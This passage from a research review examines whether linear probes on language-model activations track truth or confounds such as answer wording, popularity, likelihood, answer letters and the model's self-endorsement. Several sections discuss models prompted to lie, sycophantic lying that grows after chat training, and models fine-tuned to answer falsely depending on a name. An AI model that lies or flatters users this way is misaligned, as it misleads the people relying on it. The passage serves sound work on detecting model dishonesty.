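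Ying and colleagues also report a genuine score below chance. A probe fitted to the dishonest-prompt data had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, but false statements were labeled honest in its training data. With the labels flipped, the AUROC is about 0.72, so part of what separates true from false statements after the dishonest prompt also separates them in ordinary text. If anything, this is evidence against the view that the prompt reverses the representation of truth.

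A single probe trained on all the datasets together restored high scores on each one, about as good as those of the best probe for that dataset. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that probes fitted to a single dataset fail to find it. They don't claim that the model stops representing the truth when it lies.

It is less clear that the general direction represents truth in the ordinary sense. To succeed on both kinds of prompt, the joint probe must score a true statement as honest after one kind and as a lie after the other. It can't do this by adding a fixed amount for truth and another for the prompt, for the same reason that adding the answer and the truth value can't give correctness. The activations must already combine truth and the prompt, perhaps as a signal for whether the statement is what the prompt called for.

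It is also unclear whether the model uses this direction. When Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, directions specific to one dataset mostly made correct answers slightly more likely relative to wrong ones, while general directions made them slightly less likely. If a direction plays no part in producing answers, a reversal along it would still be a fact about the model, but it would do little to explain why the model lies.

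### What training changes

Further training could alter the representation too. Ying and colleagues compared base models, trained only to predict text, with the chat models made from them. Probes fitted to ordinary truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model. They infer that chat training moves sycophantic lying further from other kinds of falsehood, and suggest this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

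The drop is substantial, but for the Qwen models it appeared only with a more strongly regularized probe, one with a heavier penalty on large weights. The probes were fitted separately in each model, so the comparison shows how well truth transfers within a model and doesn't track one fixed direction through training. The results may also depend on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) finds that Gemma-3-12B-IT represents sycophancy about facts and about opinions in a more unified way than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

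After reinforcement learning, Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) report a mean off-domain AUC of 0.376, which is below chance.

### Context that moves the score

If the representation of truth depends on context, a probe's score should change with earlier sentences even when the model isn't answering anything. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested this by placing a premise before a statement that it either supports or contradicts. Each statement came in two versions, one ending in "is correct" and one in "is incorrect", and the score combined both so that a probe couldn't do well just by detecting the final word.

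The table gives the average scores of logistic-regression probes on Llama-2-7B, fitted to statements without premises. EntailmentBank consists of school science questions, and SNLI consists of descriptions of pictures that the model isn't given.

| Premise | EntailmentBank, supported | EntailmentBank, contradicted | SNLI, supported | SNLI, contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asserted | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
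| Denied | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| None (both kinds averaged) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The probes respond to premises that were not in their training data, but not always sensibly. On SNLI, denying the premise moved the score slightly further than asserting it. On EntailmentBank, a premise made of random characters moved individual scores about as far as the real one, though not necessarily in the right direction. The supported answers there are also the correct answers to the science questions, so some of the gap between 0.78 and 0.24 may come from knowledge the model already had without the premise. Training the probes on text with premises reduced the errors, but support from the context then coincided with the truth label in training as well.

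Schouten and colleagues then intervened in Llama-2-13B by moving a premise's activations toward "false" along the probe's direction. Scores fell by up to about ten points for statements the premise supported and rose for statements it contradicted. The researchers conclude that these directions partly cause how the model uses context, and that irrelevant context also affects them. Neither conclusion implies that the model's representation of truth has disappeared or reversed. When a premise bears on whether a statement is true, a changed score may be the right response to new information.

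In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) tried to measure how far the direction itself turns. For each statement, they told the model to complete the text with "Yes" in one prompt and "No" in another, then subtracted the activation for the false completion from that for the true one. They called the result a truth vector and measured the angle θ between the vectors with and without context.

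Across four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, the angle started near 90° in the early layers, dropped sharply in the middle layers, and then levelled off or rose. Context that contradicted what the model had learned turned the vector further than context that agreed with it. In Llama's last layer, contradicting context turned the vector 13° to 22° more than various kinds of random text did.

But these angles don't depend on which statements are true. For a true statement the vector is v = a(Yes) − a(No), and for a false one it is v = a(No) − a(Yes). The angle compares two vectors for the same statement:

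cos θ = (v with context · v without context) / (product of their lengths)

If every truth label in the dataset were wrong, both vectors would reverse and the angle θ between them would stay the same. Within one statement, truth is fixed and only the completion varies, so θ measures how far context rotates the difference between being told to say Yes and being told to say No.

Adarsh and colleagues also found that adding a direction fitted across many statements flipped nearly all the outputs in three of the four models. This shows that the direction affects the answer, but a direction that represented the answer rather than truth would do so too. They claim that context reshapes the geometry of truth, not that it erases truth.

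The angle between two probes can mislead, because two directions that look perpendicular can still rank statements alike. Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity was near zero for most pairs of truth probes, including a pair with a transfer AUROC of 0.99. The data barely varies along most of the thousands of dimensions, so differences between two probes along those dimensions have almost no effect on their scores. Cosine similarity weighted by how much the test data varies along each dimension predicted transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary version).

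### The observation the view needs

A reversal supports this view only if it persists when the model's answers are matched across conditions. To test this, a researcher could fit a probe under one condition, check that it ranks true above false among questions the model answers Yes, and then apply the frozen probe to only the Yes answers in the second condition. If the probe tracks only the answer, its AUROC there should be about 0.5, because the answer no longer varies. If it tracks an unchanged representation of truth, its AUROC should stay above 0.5. An AUROC clearly below 0.5, repeated among the No answers, would rule out the model's answer as the cause of the reversal.

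The questions compared must also have the same prescribed answer. If a prompt tells the model to lie about everything, a probe that follows the prescribed answer would reverse even among questions that got the same answer. The prompts of Adarsh and colleagues avoid this problem because they prescribe both Yes and No for every statement, true or false. Suppose the model is told to say Yes throughout and does so, and a probe that ranked true statements above false ones without context reverses that ranking when the context is added. Neither the answer given nor the prescribed answer could explain that reversal, so a changed representation of truth would become a much more plausible explanation.

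## The view that the probe reads the answer

On the rival view, the probe never measured truth, so there is no need to assume a change in how the model represents it. The probe was trained on two sets of text with different labels, and it learned whatever separated them most easily. That could be the wording of the answers, how well known or likely they are, or the letter that stands for them.

### Wording

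TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its current version has 790 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, so the labels are balanced. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) fitted a logistic regression to six properties of the answer text: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, how many words it has, how long they are, and how often they repeat. The classifier used neither the question nor a language model. On held-out questions, it still labeled 68.9% of the answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.715.

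Most of the predictive power comes from negation. About a quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Leaving out the negation count lowered the AUROC to 0.641, and leaving out both negation features lowered it to 0.592. Leaving out only the opening negation made almost no difference, presumably because the count already includes it. Word length contributed another 0.025, and the remaining features less than 0.01 each.

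Namjoo and colleagues point out an innocent reason for this. If a question assumes something false, the right answer will often be some version of "No". Negation is therefore real evidence about truth in TruthfulQA, but a probe that relies on it will fail on questions of another kind. Other benchmarks have worse problems. On HaluEval QA, where false answers average 11.2 words and true ones 2.3, the same six features reach an AUROC of 0.973. On the yes/no questions of BoolQ, they reach only 0.525.

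None of this shows that probes on a model's activations use these cues. To test this, Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 new pairs of answers to misconception questions, with the cues swapped. In each pair, the false answer is longer, opens with a negation and contains hedging, while the true answer is a plain positive statement. The researchers trained classifiers on TruthfulQA activations from nine models and tested them on the new pairs. The table gives the share of pairs in which the classifier preferred the true answer, for four of the nine models and for a classifier trained on the six text features alone.

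| Classifier reads | Cues swapped, full training set | Cues swapped, cleaned training set | Natural wording, full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.267 | 0.450 | 0.634 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.427 | 0.634 | 0.641 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.435 | 0.580 | 0.611 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.588 | 0.573 | 0.611 |
| Six text features | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.595 |

An algorithm removed the pairs that most reinforced the cues, leaving a cleaned training set of 476 pairs. On these pairs, the six features have an AUROC of just 0.528.

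Five of the nine classifiers scored below 0.5 with the full training set, and Llama's is a clear reversal. Cleaning the data raised Llama's score to 0.450. The smaller training set can't explain this improvement, because training on 476 randomly chosen pairs left Llama at 0.242. But with only 131 test pairs, 0.450 is hard to tell from chance, so cleaning removed the reversal without producing a probe that works.

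The Llama classifier also can't have relied on the six features alone, or it would have scored 0, as in the last row. Swapping the cues barely mattered for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Wording can reverse a probe's predictions, but its effect varies a lot between models.

### Well-known answers

Language models recall facts about famous people and places more reliably than facts about obscure ones. If the right answers in a dataset are mostly famous, a probe that detects fame will look like a truth probe. The same probe will score the wrong answers higher than the right ones if the question writer chose famous wrong options to make them tempting.

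In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) built two versions of a question set. They kept each question and its right answer the same but changed the three wrong options, using Wikipedia page views to measure popularity. Every wrong option is more popular than the right one in the "popular trap" version and less popular in the "reverse control" version. A score that measured only popularity would rank the right answer last in every trap question and first in every reverse question.

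The study tested 22 open models and measured the correlation between whether a model answered correctly and how popular its chosen option was. On questions from the MuSiQue dataset, the correlation averaged −0.864 in the trap version and +0.202 in the reverse version. The trap result is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because every wrong choice in that version is more popular than the right one, so even random guessing would produce a negative correlation.

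Accuracy is a better guide, and the results are mixed. Llama-3-8B got 45.5% right in the trap version and 44.9% in the reverse version, so popularity didn't hurt it. Claude-4.5-Sonnet and Gemini-2.5-Pro did worse in the trap version, with 58.7% against 67.3% for Claude and 55.4% against 64.6% for Gemini. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that very famous options are sometimes easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question, which might hide a bias toward famous options in some models.

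In another version, the right answer was "None of the above", and the wrong options were one famous name and two obscure ones. The models chose the famous name 34% of the time and the right answer 11% of the time. That leaves 55% for the two obscure names, or about 27% each, so the models were mostly avoiding "None of the above" and favored the famous name only a little.

These experiments measured what models choose and didn't involve probes. They make the worry about probes plausible, because Wikipedia popularity had an average correlation of 0.70 with the models' internal familiarity signals. A probe could pick up such a signal, but testing this would require running a probe on the trap and reverse questions.

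### Likely answers

A closely related cue is how likely a model is to produce an answer. Marks and Tegmark already showed with their likelihood probes that this can correlate positively or negatively with truth. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) explains how the usual ways of collecting training data make it easier to mistake likelihood for truth, and to make a second mistake.

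Some researchers pair each question with its right answer and a wrong answer they made up. The model would rarely produce the made-up answer, so a probe can tell the two answers apart by how likely the model is to produce them, without any information about truth.

Other researchers have the model answer questions and label its answers as right or wrong. The right answers then come mostly from questions where the model has learned the answer, and the wrong ones from questions where it hasn't. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 correctly because it has learned the answer and 40 incorrectly because it hasn't. A probe that detects only whether the model has learned the answer would have a perfect AUROC for correctness, but it would give the same score to a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

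Gekhman and colleagues therefore trained their probe only on questions that the model answered correctly when it always took the most likely next token. They used that answer as the positive example. For the negative example, they sampled answers with more randomness until the model produced a wrong one. The model might give either answer, and it probably knows the correct answer to every question in the set, so the probe can't separate the two by detecting whether the model knows the answer.

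They didn't check whether the two problems would have arisen in their setting. Their solution to the likelihood problem also looks only partial. The model produces the right answer by following its highest probabilities and the wrong one through unusually random sampling, so the right answer will usually still be more likely.

For each of about 1,700 test questions, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers, added the right one if it was missing, and measured how often each scoring method ranked right answers above wrong ones. The probe beat both the answer's likelihood and the model's own judgment of the answer in all twelve combinations of three models and four types of question. Its average advantage over the best alternative was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B. As in Liu and colleagues' comparison, some of this advantage may come from training the probe on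 labeled examples, which the alternatives lacked.

One of the questions was which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58, and gave "Volvo Buses" almost none. The probe scored "BMW" at 0.024 and "Volvo Buses" at 0.465. The example is imperfect because "Volvo" is in the question, and a probe might favor answers that repeat it. But in about 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts, which a probe that only read likelihood could not have done.

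### Letters

In a multiple-choice test, the model has to choose an option and then print its letter. A probe could read either the choice or the letter. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) separated the two in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

Wong and colleagues trained probes on school science questions to predict which of four options was correct. Some probes read the activation at the line break after the last option, and others read it at "Answer: (", immediately before the model prints its letter. They then reassigned the letters at random, left the options in the same order, and applied the probes without retraining them. For example, the letter of a correct answer listed second might change from B to D. A probe that tracks the option would still point to the second option, while a probe that tracks the letter would point to D.

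At the line break, probes on the middle layers still predicted the correct option's position in the list but failed to predict its new letter. Just before the answer, probes on the late layers predicted the new letter almost perfectly but no longer predicted the position. Wong and colleagues conclude that the models first select an option and only later determine which letter to print.

Many truth probes read the last token, where the answer letter is most strongly represented. If A is usually correct in the training questions, a probe on that token can do well by detecting A. Randomizing which letter marks the correct answer would remove that shortcut.

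Wong and colleagues used the correct option as the label and treated it as the option the model chooses. This is reasonable for easy questions, but it means the signal at the line break could represent the option the model has picked, the correct option, or both.

### Truthful training contexts

To separate a model's knowledge from its output, researchers need a model that gives wrong answers to questions it can solve. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) fine-tuned 24 such models to judge additions differently depending on a name in the prompt. The model should judge the sum correctly if the name is Alice, but act as if the first digit of every sum were one higher if the name is Bob. With Bob in the prompt, it should therefore call "3 + 29 = 42" true and "3 + 29 = 32" false.

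Mallen and Belrose trained probes on prompts with Alice's name and applied them unchanged to prompts with Bob's. As they note, the training data is truthful, so a probe could learn either the truth or the model's output. Bob's prompts distinguish the two, because on the equations where Alice and Bob disagree, a probe that follows the truth has an AUROC of 1 and one that follows the output has an AUROC of 0.

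In the middle layers, the probes mostly still tracked the truth. In a harder test, Mallen and Belrose trained probes on Alice's easy sums and applied them to Bob's hard ones. Difference-of-means probes had an average AUROC of 0.81 for the true label, and logistic regression probes had 0.74. For comparison, the models' own outputs had an AUROC of 0.89 on Alice's hard sums. These results are good evidence against the view that truthful training contexts always produce a probe for the output.

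Results from later layers fit the view better. Probes on those layers depended more on the name in the prompt, as one would expect close to the output. So two researchers who train the same kind of probe on the same data could reach opposite conclusions by choosing different layers.

Mallen and Belrose also trained probes on Bob's labels and applied them to Alice's prompts. Those probes didn't switch to the model's output either, and tended to keep following Bob's rule. A probe can therefore follow a false rule even when the context changes, so stability across contexts doesn't prove that it tracks truth. The fine-tuning may have encouraged this, since the models had to learn both rules for the same equations.

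Probes fitted without labels do worse. When Mallen and Belrose fitted the method of Burns and colleagues to a mixture of Alice's and Bob's prompts, its average AUROC on Bob's hard sums was 0.53, compared with 0.71 when they fitted it to Alice's easy sums only. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) give a general reason to expect such failures. The method requires confident and opposite scores for the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question, and they prove that arbitrary features can meet this requirement just as well as knowledge can.

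It is easy to see how. Suppose a researcher inserts an irrelevant word into half of the questions. Consider a probe with the following scores:

| Question | Score for "Yes" version | Score for "No" version |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the word | 1 | 0 |
| Doesn't contain the word | 0 | 1 |

The two scores are always opposite and as confident as possible, but they indicate only whether the word is present. For this to work, the probe needs an activation that combines the word's presence with the Yes/No ending, the kind of XOR that Marks repeatedly found in models.

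Farquhar and colleagues then showed experimentally that unsupervised probes find other prominent features instead of knowledge, including an inserted word. They expect later unsupervised methods to have similar problems, for example in distinguishing what a model knows from what a simulated character knows. Labels rule out an inserted word if it is equally common among true and false examples, but they don't rule out a feature that matches the labels, such as the output in Alice's prompts.

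### Probes that are right when the model is wrong

If a probe reads only the model's answer, it should be wrong whenever the model is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports a case where this prediction fails badly. The study uses Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. The model answers logic questions whose three options are True, False and Unknown.

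Kirin trained a probe to predict which option the model would give. On 155 wrong answers, however, the probe tracked the truth much more closely than it tracked the model's answer, picking the right option 69.7% of the time and the model's own option only 17.4% of the time.

That can happen for the same reason that a truth probe can end up reading the answer. Ouro-RLTT is usually right on these questions (in one test set, 59 of 735 answers were wrong), so the model's option and the right option were mostly the same in training. The probe could have learned either, and it apparently learned the right option. The model's answer may therefore not always be the easier of the two to read.

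Another possible explanation is that the probe reads the answer the model was most likely to give, which would be right more often than the sampled answer. Kirin sampled four answers per question with some randomness, so the model may have given a wrong answer even when the right one was more likely. Questions that the model gets wrong in every sample would be a better test.

Another of Kirin's results shows how much a probe can get from the text alone. A probe on the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, before it had stated an answer, predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct. In 73 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, it scored the right one higher 74% of the time. But a simple classifier based on which words occur in those 48 tokens did so 75% of the time. Over a larger set of pairs, the probe did well when the wrong answer came sooner than the right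 one (76%) and no better than chance otherwise (52%). It seems to have detected signs in the text that the model was about to answer too quickly, which are unrelated to which option is true.

Experiments on arithmetic give stronger evidence that activations contain more than the model's answer. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B addition problems such as "652+185" and read its activations at the last token before the answer. They trained one set of probes to predict the first digit of the model's output and another to predict the first digit of the true sum. In the last layers, the best probes of both kinds were more than 90% accurate.

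The true-sum probes can't have done this by reading the output. Sun and colleagues balanced the data so that the model got about half of the additions wrong. A probe that always returned the model's digit would therefore have been right only about half the time. Even if the probes made no mistakes on the additions the model got right, they must have found the true digit in roughly 80% of those it got wrong.

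The probes for the sum might have done the addition themselves, since the prompt contains both numbers. To check this, Sun and colleagues trained probes on layer 5 to read the individual digits of the two numbers. These were 88% to 100% accurate, but probes couldn't predict the true sum reliably until much deeper in the model. Sun and colleagues argue that probes doing the addition should have predicted the sum reliably as soon as the digits were available.

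This argument is decent but not conclusive. It shows that a probe trained on a few hundred examples can't learn to add from the way layer 5 stores the digits. Later layers may store them in a more convenient form, or may have already computed part of the sum. The first digit of 652 + 185 is 6 + 1 plus the carry from 5 + 8, so a probe that finds the 7 and the carry separately only has to add them. Sun and colleagues think it likely that the probes do something like this, refining partial and noisy information about the result that the model doesn't fully use.

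Results from Sun and colleagues rule out one simple version of the objection. If the activations stored the two numbers as plain quantities along some directions, a linear probe could add them, divide by 100, subtract a half and round to get the first digit. But when they tried a linear probe that outputs a number and rounds it, it did poorly in every layer. The successful probes treated the ten digits as separate classes or as points on a circle.

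The objection that a probe might compute the answer itself hardly applies to the questions that Gekhman and colleagues used. A probe can add two numbers encoded in the activations, but it can't derive a book's author from the title.

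## The view that the probe reads the model's own endorsement of its answer

Models tend to endorse their right answers more often than their wrong ones, so a probe trained on correctness labels could learn to detect endorsement instead of correctness. It would then fail on the model's confident mistakes, which are the ones people most want to catch.

In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Yi-Long Lu aims to separate correctness from the model's verdict by using answers on which they disagree.

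### Collecting the disagreements

Lu used four instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B) and two question sets. The Math set has 5,549 problems with numeric answers, and the Movies set has 17,856 questions about who played a given character in a given film. Each model answered every question eight times with some randomness. Lu kept the questions that received both right and wrong answers, and picked one of each per question.

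In a separate turn, the same model had to answer Yes or No to "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" Lu kept a pair only if the model put at least 70% of its probability on one side for both answers. This gives four types of answer:

| | Model endorses it | Model rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

For example, if a model answers that 14 × 14 is 197 and then gives Yes a probability of 0.86, the answer is wrong but endorsed (C).

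Correctness and self-judgement coincide in types A and D, so the test is to compare right answers the model rejects (B) with wrong answers it endorses (C). A probe should score B higher if it tracks correctness and C higher if it tracks self-judgement. Lu took the activations at the last token of the answer, before the model saw the question about its belief, so the probe can't just be reading the Yes or No.

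### What the fitted directions contain

Let μA to μD be the average activations for the four types. Lu compares three directions:

w(mixed) = μA − μD

w(judgement) = ½[(μA − μB) + (μC − μD)]

w(correctness) = ½[(μA − μC) + (μB − μD)]

The judgement direction is the difference between endorsed and rejected answers, computed separately for right and wrong answers and then averaged. The correctness direction is the difference between right and wrong answers, computed separately for endorsed and rejected answers and averaged in the same way. The mixed direction is what a researcher would get from data in which the model's verdict is always correct, and it equals the sum of the other two.

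Lu then assumes a simple model of the activations, which in slightly simplified notation is

h = m + o·c + s·j + o·s·k + noise

Here o is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and s is +1 for an endorsed answer and −1 for a rejected one. The vectors c and j are the effects that go with correctness and self-judgement, k allows the two to interact, and m is the overall average. Inserting the four combinations of o and s gives w(judgement) = 2j, w(correctness) = 2c and w(mixed) = 2c + 2j. The average difference between wrong endorsed and right rejected answers is μC − μB = 2j − 2c. Along the mixed direction, the gap in their average scores is therefore

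(2j − 2c) · (2j + 2c) = 4(|j|² − |c|²)

So the mixed direction follows self-judgement whenever self-judgement has the larger effect on the activations, regardless of the angle between the two effects.

Lu doesn't derive when the correctness direction itself would reverse, but the same model gives the condition. Along w(correctness), wrong endorsed answers outscore right rejected ones on average by

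(2j − 2c) · 2c = 4(c · j − |c|²)

If θ is the angle between c and j, this is positive exactly when |j| cos θ > |c|. The two effects must point partly in the same direction, and the wider the angle between them, the larger the effect of self-judgement must be. If they are perpendicular, the correctness direction can't reverse, however large that effect is.

In a made-up two-dimensional example with no interaction or noise, c = (1, 0) and j = (1.2, 1.6). Self-judgement has twice the effect of correctness, and the angle between c and j is about 53°.

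| Type of answer | Activation | Score on w(mixed) | Score on w(correctness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, endorsed (A) | (2.2, 1.6) | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Right, rejected (B) | (−0.2, −1.6) | −6.0 | −0.4 |
| Wrong, endorsed (C) | (0.2, 1.6) | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| Wrong, rejected (D) | (−2.2, −1.6) | −14.8 | −4.4 |

Wrong endorsed answers score higher than right rejected ones along both directions. Among answers with the same verdict, right ones still score higher than wrong ones along the correctness direction (4.4 against 0.4 for endorsed answers, and −0.4 against −4.4 for rejected ones). Along the direction (0.64, −0.48), which is perpendicular to j, every right answer scores 0.64 and every wrong one −0.64. A reversal along w(correctness) can therefore occur even when a model's activations separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

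The condition changes slightly when a researcher fits the direction on one task and tests it on another. The correctness direction from the first task must then overlap more with the second task's self-judgement effect than with that task's correctness effect. This can happen simply because activations reflect correctness in largely different ways in the two tasks.

### What transferred between mathematics and films

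Lu fitted the directions on one set of questions and then, without refitting them, used them to rank the correct answers the model had rejected and the wrong answers it had endorsed in the other set. The table gives AUROCs averaged over layers between 40% and 80% of each model's depth. The last column is for the ordinary difference of class means, fitted to correctness labels alone.

| Model | Fitted on → tested on | w(judgement), for self-judgement | w(correctness), for correctness | Correctness labels only, for correctness |
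|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Math → Movies | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.278 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Movies → Math | 0.670 | 0.368 | 0.347 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Math → Movies | 0.823 | 0.222 | 0.206 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Movies → Math | 0.572 | 0.434 | 0.433 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Math → Movies | 0.708 | 0.286 | 0.279 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Movies → Math | 0.781 | 0.215 | 0.212 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Math → Movies | 0.928 | 0.167 | 0.126 |
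| OLMo-3-7B | Movies → Math | 0.776 | 0.441 | 0.314 |

The judgement direction scored above chance in all eight cases, with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction scored below chance in all eight, from 0.167 to 0.441, and only the confidence interval for OLMo's Movies → Math result included 0.5. Lu reports the last column the other way round, as the chance that a wrong endorsed answer outscores a right rejected one, which ranged from 0.567 to 0.874.

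The last column matters most for ordinary probing, because a researcher who had never asked the model for its verdict would have fitted the same direction. The reversal seems to come mostly from an overlap between the two effects, and not from the models endorsing right answers more often than wrong ones. The w(correctness) column, which balances the four types, is nearly as bad in most rows. OLMo endorsed 71% of its right answers and 61% of its wrong ones in Math, a gap of only ten points, yet the resulting direction had an AUROC of 0.126 on Movies. Balancing made a sizeable difference only for OLMo's Movies → Math result, where the gap in the training data was 51 points.

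Another of Lu's results fits this explanation. Lu compared answers to the same question, using all four types of answer, to estimate how much the score on the transferred correctness direction depended on correctness and on self-judgement. Both coefficients were positive in all eight cases, but the one for self-judgement was two to four times as large. In the made-up example too, the direction carries some information about correctness but depends more on self-judgement.

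The reason the effects overlap is less clear. One possibility is that endorsement comes in degrees, and the model endorses right answers more strongly than wrong ones. Comparing right with wrong endorsed answers would then still partly compare strong with weak endorsement, and dividing answers into just two groups wouldn't remove this difference in strength. Lu found much the same pattern with a stricter cut-off of 80%, which is some evidence against this explanation but doesn't exclude it.

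The two AUROCs for each transfer are also not independent evidence. Correctness and self-judgement are opposite labels on these answers, so if w(judgement) and w(correctness) were the same direction, their AUROCs would sum to exactly 1. In seven of the eight rows the sum is between 0.99 and 1.10. The "correctness direction" may therefore be mostly another estimate of the judgement direction.

Lu also trained and tested within each task, using different questions for each step. The judgement direction again worked in all eight combinations of model and task, with AUROCs from 0.649 to 0.915. The correctness direction was below chance in seven, though both results for Qwen2.5-7B were close enough to 0.5 to be noise. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on Math, where the correctness direction scored 0.693, slightly above the judgement direction's 0.652. This shows that a linear direction can track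 correctness against the model's own verdict. But the direction fitted to Llama's Math answers scored 0.222 on Movies, so whatever it tracked was specific to mathematics.

### Letters, likelihood and length

An answer-identity confound is unlikely in these transfers, because a direction fitted on numbers can't succeed or fail on actors by detecting particular answers. Lu also tested answer letters directly, applying the same directions to multiple-choice questions from MMLU and to TruthfulQA with two options per question. Lu inserted each possible letter as the model's answer and asked for a verdict as before. Across the 16 combinations of model, training task and test, AUROCs ranged from 0.544 to 0.823 for the judgement direction and from 0.206 to 0.487 for the correctness direction.

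Lu then removed the part of each score that a regression could predict from the letter, its probability and its token count. The judgement direction still did better than the correctness direction in 15 of 16 cases, with confidence intervals for the difference above zero. The exception was OLMo's Movies direction on TruthfulQA, where the difference was −0.030.

Lu reports only the difference between the two AUROCs for this control, which doesn't always show whether the correctness direction stayed below 0.5. But because no AUROC can exceed 1, it must have been below 0.5 in the four cases where the difference was above 0.5. Two of those cases, for Llama on MMLU, depend on just 13 right answers that the model rejected. The other two are for Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, where the differences of 0.620 and 0.566 put the correctness AUROC at no more than 0.380 and 0.434. In the Qwen cases at least,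 the reversal survived controlling for the answer letter.

The probe could also be reading the word "Yes", which marks every endorsed answer. To test this, Lu asked for the verdicts on the multiple-choice questions again, once with X for correct and Y for incorrect and once with the letters swapped, and averaged the two. In all 16 cases, the correctness direction stayed below chance (0.176 to 0.459) and the judgement direction stayed above it (0.575 to 0.858). Both directions still came from the original Yes/No verdicts, so this control covers only the test data.

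Likelihood explains little of the reversal. On Movies, ranking answers by average log-probability puts correct answers the model rejected above wrong answers it endorsed in all four models, the opposite of the probes' ranking. On Math, it puts the wrong endorsed answers first, most clearly in OLMo. When Lu adjusted for log-probability and answer length, OLMo's Movies → Math difference fell from 0.334 to 0.180, so likelihood may account for part of that result. All eight differences were still positive after this adjustment, with confidence intervals above zero.

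Matching the two groups on the total length of question and answer gave similar results. The smallest difference after matching was 0.198. For Llama's Movies → Math transfer, where the groups had very different lengths, matching raised the difference from 0.138 to about 0.4. But the matched sets kept as little as 18% of the answers, so they are less representative than the full sets.

### How the selection limits the result

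These results come from a narrow selection of answers. Qwen2.5-7B produced both a usable right answer and a usable wrong answer for 1,101 of the 17,856 Movies records, and 912 of those pairs passed the confidence filter. For OLMo on Math, 362 of 1,584 pairs passed. Lu states that the sample can't show how common confident disagreements are in normal use.

The confidence filter seems to matter less. Without it, the judgement direction beat the correctness direction in 228 of 280 combinations of model, transfer and layer, compared with 252 at the 70% cut-off. But every analysis of Math and Movies uses only questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. This excludes questions that a model always gets wrong in the same way, and confident falsehoods may well be answers to such questions.

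The balance between wrong answers endorsed and right answers rejected also varies widely. In Math, Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 1,719 wrong answers and rejected 168 right ones. In Movies, Llama rejected 1,853 of its 2,780 right answers, so its verdicts there were poor evidence of whether an answer was right.

A model's verdicts can also depend on how the researcher asks for them. With Yes/No labels, OLMo's confident disagreements on MMLU consisted of 70 right answers it rejected and 128 wrong answers it endorsed. With the averaged X/Y labels, they consisted of 4 and 857. Qwen2.5-7B shifted the other way, from 112 rejected right answers and 189 endorsed wrong ones to 260 and 32. An AUROC that rests on four right answers is very weak evidence, and OLMo's intervals there are wide as a result. The shifts also raise the question of whether "the model's endorsement" is one stable thing. The ranking mostly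 held under both ways of asking, but a researcher who used only one would describe these models quite differently from a researcher who used only the other.

### Answers the model keeps

One can also look for endorsement in what the model does after it answers. In *Not One Belief*, Duc-Vinh Tran trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answers to trivia questions were correct, froze it, and tracked its score after the user replied. The probe took the last layer's activations, averaged over the answer's tokens, and gave a score between 0 and 1.

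On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's scores rose by an average of 0.38 for the 81 answers that were wrong and stayed wrong when the user asked the model to answer again. The score rose by 0.64 when the user supplied the right answer and the model adopted it, and fell when the model gave up a right answer for a wrong one the user suggested. A truth probe's score should have risen only for the corrected answers, so Tran concludes that the score tracks the answer the model keeps.

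These rises are weaker evidence than they look, because the probe had been trained on the same questions. It separated right from wrong first answers perfectly, so the wrong ones scored near 0 and almost any change would raise their scores. In all 24 combinations of model and dataset, scores rose on the answers that stayed wrong, but this is close to what one would expect from overfitting. For some models, between 29% and 59% of probes trained on shuffled labels showed a rise at least as large as the real probe's.

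Tran therefore repeated the analysis on questions the probe hadn't seen, for the answers that stayed wrong:

- On Qwen2.5-7B, the score rose by 0.321 when the user asked again and by 0.324 when the user agreed with the wrong answer.
- Llama-3-8B showed smaller rises of 0.201 and 0.119, after Tran cut off text that the model had generated past the end of its answers.
- On Qwen2-7B, both changes were too small to distinguish from zero.
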